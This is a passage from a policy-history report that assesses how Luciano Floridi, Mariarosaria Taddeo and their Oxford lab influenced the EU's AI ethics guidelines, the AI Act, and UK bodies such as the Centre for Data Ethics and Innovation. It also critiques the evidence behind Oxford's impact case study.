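Palladino, a political scientist at the University of Salerno, studied whether the expert group was an "epistemic community", the political science term for a network of specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Palladino also asked whether the group's texts converged on protecting fundamental rights in digital technology, and whether the group spread those ideas to governments and companies.

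For the first question, Palladino used members' biographies to map which organisations they shared. Twenty-nine of the 52 formed one connected network, largely of people with academic or technical backgrounds. Another seven, all from private firms, formed a separate network, and the remaining 16 shared no affiliation with any other member. Members from different parts of the main network had signed or co-written the same documents on AI ethics, including the AI4People article.

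Palladino then collected members' articles, statements and reports on AI, coded the ideas in them by hand, and linked each idea to the people who had expressed it. This was possible for 40 members. Twenty-eight of them wrote that AI brings both potential and risks, 25 wanted "human-centric" AI and 23 mentioned transparency. Members disagreed mainly about regulation. Business members warned against heavy rules, while civil society members asked for specific legislation. Palladino concluded that the group was an epistemic community and that the Guidelines expressed its shared beliefs.

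To assess the group's influence, Palladino looked for references to the Guidelines in later policy documents. The Commission supported them in a communication of April 2019 and referred to them again in its White Paper on AI of February 2020. More than 12 national and international documents also mentioned them, including the AI strategies of Italy, Norway and Malta. In the version published in *Telecommunications Policy*, Palladino (2021) also concluded that the group was able to influence the Commission's later policymaking.

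This is good evidence that officials used the Guidelines, but weaker evidence that the group changed what they did. The Commission had asked for the Guidelines and already wanted "human-centric" AI that people would trust. It may have cited the experts partly to support a policy it had already chosen, a use of expert groups that Palladino's literature review describes. Some statements in the sample also date from after the group was created, so they could reflect its discussions as well as earlier agreement.

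The study does not isolate the effect of Floridi or any other individual. The Commission did not publish transcripts of the meetings, and Palladino could not reconstruct who persuaded whom. The study's count of 15 members who expressed the idea coded as "explicability" is not clear evidence of the lab's influence. Palladino uses the word for explanations of how a system reaches decisions and counts accountability separately, so the figure does not show how many members used AI4People's broader concept.

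### From the Guidelines to the AI Act

The expert group's official tasks included helping the Commission prepare legislative proposals, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). But the Commission had warned in its call for applications that the group's texts would not bind it to any specific follow-up.

The Commission used this freedom from the start. In the White Paper, it reasoned that existing law on data protection, discrimination and product safety already covered most of the seven requirements. It considered new obligations, for example on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, only for high-risk uses of AI. Two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

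The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to EUobserver, the proposal used only five of the seven requirements. The Commission explained the omission in a footnote, saying that "environmental and social well-being are aspirational principles", too vague for a legal act and too hard to put into practice. The Guidelines treat these as a single requirement, so EUobserver either counted the two halves separately or did not identify the other missing requirement. The wellbeing requirement had taken over much of the content of beneficence, the general duty to do good. That duty had already been dropped as a principle, and the proposal now left it out as a legal requirement too.

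Floridi's analysis appeared six weeks after the proposal and was mostly favourable. He welcomed the proposal's basis in human dignity and fundamental rights, its emphasis on human oversight, and its refusal to give AI systems legal personality. He also wrote that the proposal "explicitly adopts" the expert group's guidelines, which is an overstatement if the Commission left out at least one requirement.

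His criticisms are more revealing about the lab's influence:

- He wanted stronger ways for people to obtain redress for harm, and pointed out that this had been one of AI4People's main recommendations.
- He disliked the term "human-centric", which the expert group itself had used, because it suggests that the environment exists only to serve people.
- He thought the Commission had confused two kinds of high-risk system: those that do harm if they fail, such as a self-driving car, and those that do harm if someone uses them, such as mass biometric surveillance.
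- He considered it unrealistic to demand training data that are complete and free of errors, and suggested minimum thresholds.

If Floridi had closely shaped the proposal, he would presumably have had less to correct, at least on redress, where he could cite his own project's recommendation.

The Act adopted in 2024 mentions the Guidelines several times, but only weakly. *Recital 27* names the expert group and lists all seven requirements, including the one on wellbeing, but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". Under *Recital 7*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rules for high-risk AI should "take into account" the Guidelines. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but create no duties of their own.

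Article 95, one of the operative articles, requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to make it easier to draw up voluntary codes of conduct, which may include elements of the Guidelines and measures to reduce AI's environmental impact. Some of the Guidelines' requirements, most clearly human oversight, did become binding for high-risk systems, but as separate provisions that officials and legislators had rewritten.

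The EU later wrote red lines into law. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places. Metzinger's group had wanted to rule out the scoring of citizens and identification by face, and both have counterparts in the Act, though the ban on identification is narrower than the group wanted. The group had also wanted to rule out autonomous weapons, but the Act exempts military systems. This does not show that the working group brought about these bans. Access Now, for one, also urged the Commission to set red lines after the expert group declined to.

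### The Act in late 2026

The Act applies in stages, and the EU has already postponed some of its most important rules. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026) describes an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The briefing gives 29 May 2026 as the law's adoption date, but *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) places the Parliament's vote in June.

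Eight of the Act's nine prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The amendment added the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which applies from 2 December 2026. Most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but those for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and education will now apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

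One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the law, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one relevant standard by October 2026. Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules excessive, called the amendment "more cosmetic than real" because it postponed the rules without fixing them. Under recital 7, the high-risk rules should also take the Guidelines into account. With the delay, companies will not have to comply with the rules until more than eight years after the expert group published the Guidelines, or more than nine for regulated products.

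## The lab's members on UK advisory bodies

Floridi held more posts in the UK than in Brussels. The UK bodies were smaller, and he chaired three of them. Taddeo's public work in the UK was mainly on defence. The UK bodies produced nothing as prominent as the Guidelines, but officials once copied a sentence by Floridi and Taddeo almost word for word.

### The Data Ethics Group

In February 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended that the government create a "Council of Data Ethics" within the Alan Turing Institute. The government's reply, in the committee's *The big data dilemma* (2016), was encouraging but vague. Ministers accepted the case for independent oversight, agreed to consider how to set up a council, and called the Turing "well placed to play a leading role".

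A workshop that the Alan Turing Institute held to plan its research on data ethics led to a paper by Floridi and Taddeo, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *What is data ethics?* (2016). In January 2017 the Turing announced the Data Ethics Group. Floridi chaired it, joined by an economist, two legal scholars, a philosopher and a political scientist. The group was to lead the Turing's research agenda in data ethics and advise its staff on good practice. This was narrower than the task ministers had described, which was to offer leadership on data science "across all sectors". The group may have been the Turing's response to the committee's proposal, but the institute did not present it as the promised council.

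The group's work is visible mainly in documents that other people wrote. The Turing's 2019 guide for the public sector acknowledges the group but doesn't name any idea it supplied. The civil servants who revised the government's guidance on data ethics for its 2020 edition made further edits after feedback from Charles Raab, the group's political scientist. But they consulted him as an expert on privacy and regulation, and he worked at Edinburgh and had no post at DELab. Floridi still chaired the group in November 2018. It is unclear when the group stopped meeting.

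### Where the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation came from

Floridi also sat on a working group on data governance convened by two of the UK's national academies, the British Academy and the Royal Society, according to his Oxford Internet Institute page. In its report, published on 29 June 2017, the group called for a new independent body to oversee how the country governs data, according to the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017). The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in its Budget on 22 November.

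In *The importance of governance in today's data driven world*, Davis (2018), the British Academy's head of policy, called the CDEI "in part a direct response" to the working group's recommendation. The academy had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's own account partly supports the claim. In its *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) said the Centre grew out of a manifesto commitment and "a number of wider calls" for such a body. A footnote cites three of these calls, from the academies, the Commons committee and the Royal Statistical Society. An annex lists the academies' report as one of 14 reports and initiatives that helped to shape the plans.

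The academies published their report three weeks after the general election of 8 June 2017. The Conservative Party, which formed the government, had already made a promise on data ethics in its manifesto.

The academies' report had a clearer effect on the Centre's design. In their consultation response, the British Academy and Royal Society pointed out that the three functions DCMS proposed mirrored those they had proposed themselves.

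| The academies' proposed body, June 2017 | The CDEI, as DCMS planned it in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Anticipate, monitor and evaluate | Analyse and anticipate |
| Build practices and set standards | Agree and articulate best practice |
| Clarify, enforce and remedy | Advise on the need for action |

The first two rows are so similar that coincidence is unlikely. In the third, the academies wanted their body to make sure that somebody enforced the rules and remedied harm, though not necessarily to do so itself, but DCMS limited the CDEI to advice. The academies also wanted a body independent of government, whereas DCMS sponsored the CDEI and made its chair accountable to the Secretary of State.

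The report was one of several reasons the Centre was created, and probably the main model for its list of functions. Floridi was a member of the group that produced the report, but the public documents do not show which parts he argued for.

### The first board and its work

The UK government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics* names Floridi as one of 11 board members besides the chair, Roger Taylor, founder of a healthcare data company. The others included a bishop, a former head of the communications regulator Ofcom, and the fertility expert Robert Winston. DCMS chose the members through an open competition, for two-year terms from 26 November 2018.

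DCMS had suggested six themes for the Centre in its consultation, beginning with targeting and fairness. Those two became the Centre's first projects, one on how companies use data to shape what people see online and the other on bias in decisions made with algorithms. The government announced the projects on the same day as the board, so the new members are unlikely to have chosen them.

The Centre grew from three staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021 and published 12 reports, according to the CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), a review of its first two years. In February 2020, its report on online targeting recommended that a regulator oversee the systems social media platforms use to recommend content and show advertisements. The regulator would be able to audit algorithms and give researchers secure access to the platforms' data. The CDEI wrote in the review that the government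 had adopted "the spirit of these recommendations" in its draft Online Safety Bill. The CDEI had also advised three regulators to coordinate their work, and they later set up a joint forum.

The second report (November 2020) covered bias in policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. The CDEI then helped the Cabinet Office develop a standard for openness about algorithms in the public sector. Although the CDEI was assessing itself, this is a respectable record for a small advisory body. But the CDEI did not attribute any of these results to a particular board member, and its staff did much of the research.

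Floridi had left the CDEI's board by the autumn of 2021, most likely that summer with the other departing members of the first board. The CDEI published its review in July as the first board's tenure ended, and DCMS announced a new board in September. The CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* do not list Floridi among those present at the new board's first meeting on 27 October, but they do list four members of the original board, including Edwina Dunn, the interim chair.

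By then the Centre was losing some of its independence from government. In 2018 DCMS had promised to put it on a statutory footing "as soon as possible" and called this critical to its independence. In a ministerial statement in September 2021, the government said that the CDEI would not report to Parliament separately from DCMS (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2021). The advisory board closed on 9 September 2023, according to a notice on the CDEI's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2022). The Centre itself continued to operate, and Daniels (2023) interviewed its executive director that October for *Institutions of Innovation*. The government has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

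### A definition in government guidance

*What is Data Ethics?* (Floridi and Taddeo, 2016), which came out of the Turing workshop, contains the clearest British example of borrowed wording. It divides data ethics into data, algorithms and practices, the same three parts that the lab's 2018 yearbook later repeated. It lists examples of each part in brackets, including seven activities under data, from generation and recording to sharing and use.

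The glossary of the UK government's *Data Ethics Framework* (2020), which is guidance for public servants who work with data, gives nearly the same definition and cites the 2016 paper. It includes all 15 of the bracketed examples in the same order.

Officials changed Floridi and Taddeo's "ethics" to "applied ethics", said that the field also describes value judgements, and added that it requires a sound knowledge of data protection law. In a second paragraph, they set out the aims of data ethics and also cited a 2018 guide co-written by Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the EU expert group.

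The officials may have wanted a definition because of workshops they had run, in which people from the public sector, universities, civil society and industry applied the previous edition to a fictional policy problem. According to the government's notes on method, one finding was that some terms needed defining. The officials may also have already known of Floridi, who had co-chaired a working group on ethics in data science at the Cabinet Office, the department that developed the first edition of the framework in 2016.

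This is strong evidence that officials used the paper, but its effect on policy was small. The definition sets out what the subject covers but doesn't help a civil servant decide whether to go ahead with a particular project. The credit also doesn't strictly belong to DELab, since the paper appeared six months before the lab opened and its authors gave the Oxford Internet Institute and the Turing as their affiliations. The guidance has also changed since then. Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) introduced a new framework for AI as well as data in December 2025.

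### Start-ups, Parliament and the contact-tracing app

Floridi's other British posts were briefer or further from government policy. At Digital Catapult, he chaired the ethics committee of Machine Intelligence Garage, one of the agency's innovation programmes. The committee's advice would mainly have affected companies' products.

Floridi's parliamentary role is better documented. Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to chair board advising UK Parliamentary Commission* (2018) reports that Darren Jones, the commission's co-founder, wanted to consult industry, consumer groups and trade unions and then develop policy recommendations. Jones and the other founder, Lee Rowley, later chaired an inquiry into data and technology ethics for the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics. The inquiry was probably the commission under a new name. Policy Connect (2019), the think tank that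 ran the inquiry with the parliamentary group, lists Floridi among the eight members of the inquiry's steering group.

The inquiry received 30 written submissions and held four roundtables, on education, autonomous vehicles, healthcare and policing. In May 2019 it made nine recommendations, including that people should have a right to an explanation of the factors behind an algorithm's decision about them, and that organisations providing public services should have clear lines of accountability for their use of data and algorithms. Together these two resemble what AI4People calls explicability, which combines understanding with accountability. But both demands were common by 2019, and the recommendations do not use the term.

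Floridi's view is easier to identify in the recommendations about Parliament. He argued that a dedicated select committee "would be vital" in managing competing demands on the CDEI and representing citizens. The inquiry asked Parliament to consider creating such a committee. It also recommended that the law establishing the CDEI require an annual report to Parliament, but the government decided against this in 2021. During the inquiry, Floridi was both a CDEI board member and an adviser to MPs who wanted Parliament to supervise the CDEI more closely.

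In 2020 Floridi joined the ethics board for the contact-tracing app that NHSX, the health service's technology unit, was building. Jonathan Montgomery, a former chair of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, chaired the board, which advised the group overseeing the app. That June the government abandoned the version it had been testing, and in September it launched a different one based on technology from Apple and Google. The CDEI's review cites more than 20 million downloads of the app and almost 600,000 infections averted. These figures are for the second version, so they are poor evidence for the value of the ethics board's work on the first.

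### Taddeo and defence

From 2021 to 2025 Taddeo held an ethics fellowship at the Turing, funded by Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Taddeo also led a Dstl-funded project on ethical principles for AI in national security and defence. In 2021 Taddeo and three co-authors proposed five such principles in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*. The ministry published its own five principles in June 2022.

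| Taddeo and colleagues, 2021 | Closest counterpart in the ministry's principles, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Justified and overridable uses | None by name |
| Just and transparent systems and processes | Understanding; bias and harm mitigation |
| Human moral responsibility | Responsibility |
| Meaningful human control | Responsibility, which includes human control |
| Reliable AI systems | Reliability |

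The ministry's remaining principle, human-centricity, requires it to assess a system's good and bad effects on people. The two lists overlap a good deal, but the closest matches are the least distinctive, since the US Department of Defense had included "responsible" and "reliable" among its five principles in 2020. The ministry did not adopt the most unusual principle on Taddeo's list, that people should be able to justify and override each use of AI.

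Outside ethicists could have affected the ministry's text through at least two channels. Taddeo sat on its Ethics Advisory Panel, and the CDEI reported in July 2021 that it was helping the ministry develop ethical principles for AI. Taddeo's work may well have informed the text, but similar headings are not enough to establish that.

### Oxford's impact case study

The strongest claims for Floridi's influence in the UK come from his university. For the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, Oxford's philosophers submitted *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, a case study covering Floridi's work up to 2020. Departments submit these case studies to show their effects outside academia, and the results help determine their public funding, so they have every reason to make the best case they can. The evidence for this case study's main claims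 about British policy varies widely in quality.

| Oxford's claim | Evidence Oxford cites | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi provided the CDEI's definition of data ethics | Pages from the CDEI's website | Borrowed wording |
| His work changed the thinking of MPs and documents used to audit AI | Letter from Lord Clement-Jones, September 2020 | Testimony in general terms |
| He helped to keep pandemic technology open to ethical challenge | Letter from Roger Taylor, January 2021 | Testimony about taking part |
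| He contributed to CDEI projects on bias and credit ratings | A CDEI interim report | Collective work credited to one member |
| He influenced the ethics of the contact-tracing app | A CDEI blog post and evidence to Parliament from techUK | Membership, and praise for an appointment |

The claim about the definition is the most specific and believable, given what the government did with the same definition in 2020. Oxford also makes the broader claim that the methodology to which Floridi contributed "informs all their work", but a definition can hardly have determined what the Centre found about online advertising or recruitment software.

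Clement-Jones chaired the House of Lords committee on AI and was well placed to judge. In the passage Oxford quotes, he credits Floridi's work with "a major impact" on government, business and academia, but names no law, policy or document that changed. The one exchange of ideas that is easy to date went the other way, from the Lords committee, which published five principles that AI4People later used as a source. Taylor is more specific about what Floridi did, in a letter praising his efforts to ensure that the UK's use of technology against Covid-19 faced ethical debate, though that debate may not have changed any decision.

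Oxford's argument is weakest on the CDEI's projects. Oxford describes Floridi as an active member of all the meetings at which the Centre introduced changes, then lists work with the Home Office, research on the fairness of credit ratings, and efforts to reduce bias in recruitment. Any other board member could have claimed these projects on the same grounds.

In May 2020 techUK, a trade association for technology companies, told Parliament that having experts such as Floridi on the app's ethics board was "very positive". It was welcoming the board's creation, months before the public could download the final app, and could not have known what the board would achieve. Oxford nevertheless lists the statement as evidence about the importance of his work in "ensuring that the tracing app was ethical".

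The case study also presents the lab's ideas carelessly. It defines explicability as explainability for experts and transparency for everyone else, which leaves out accountability, half of the principle in the AI4People article. It names Floridi as the only researcher behind the work, although he and Taddeo together wrote the 2016 definition that is the case study's best evidence of influence on British policy. The 2016 paper is not among the six publications that Oxford lists as the underlying research.
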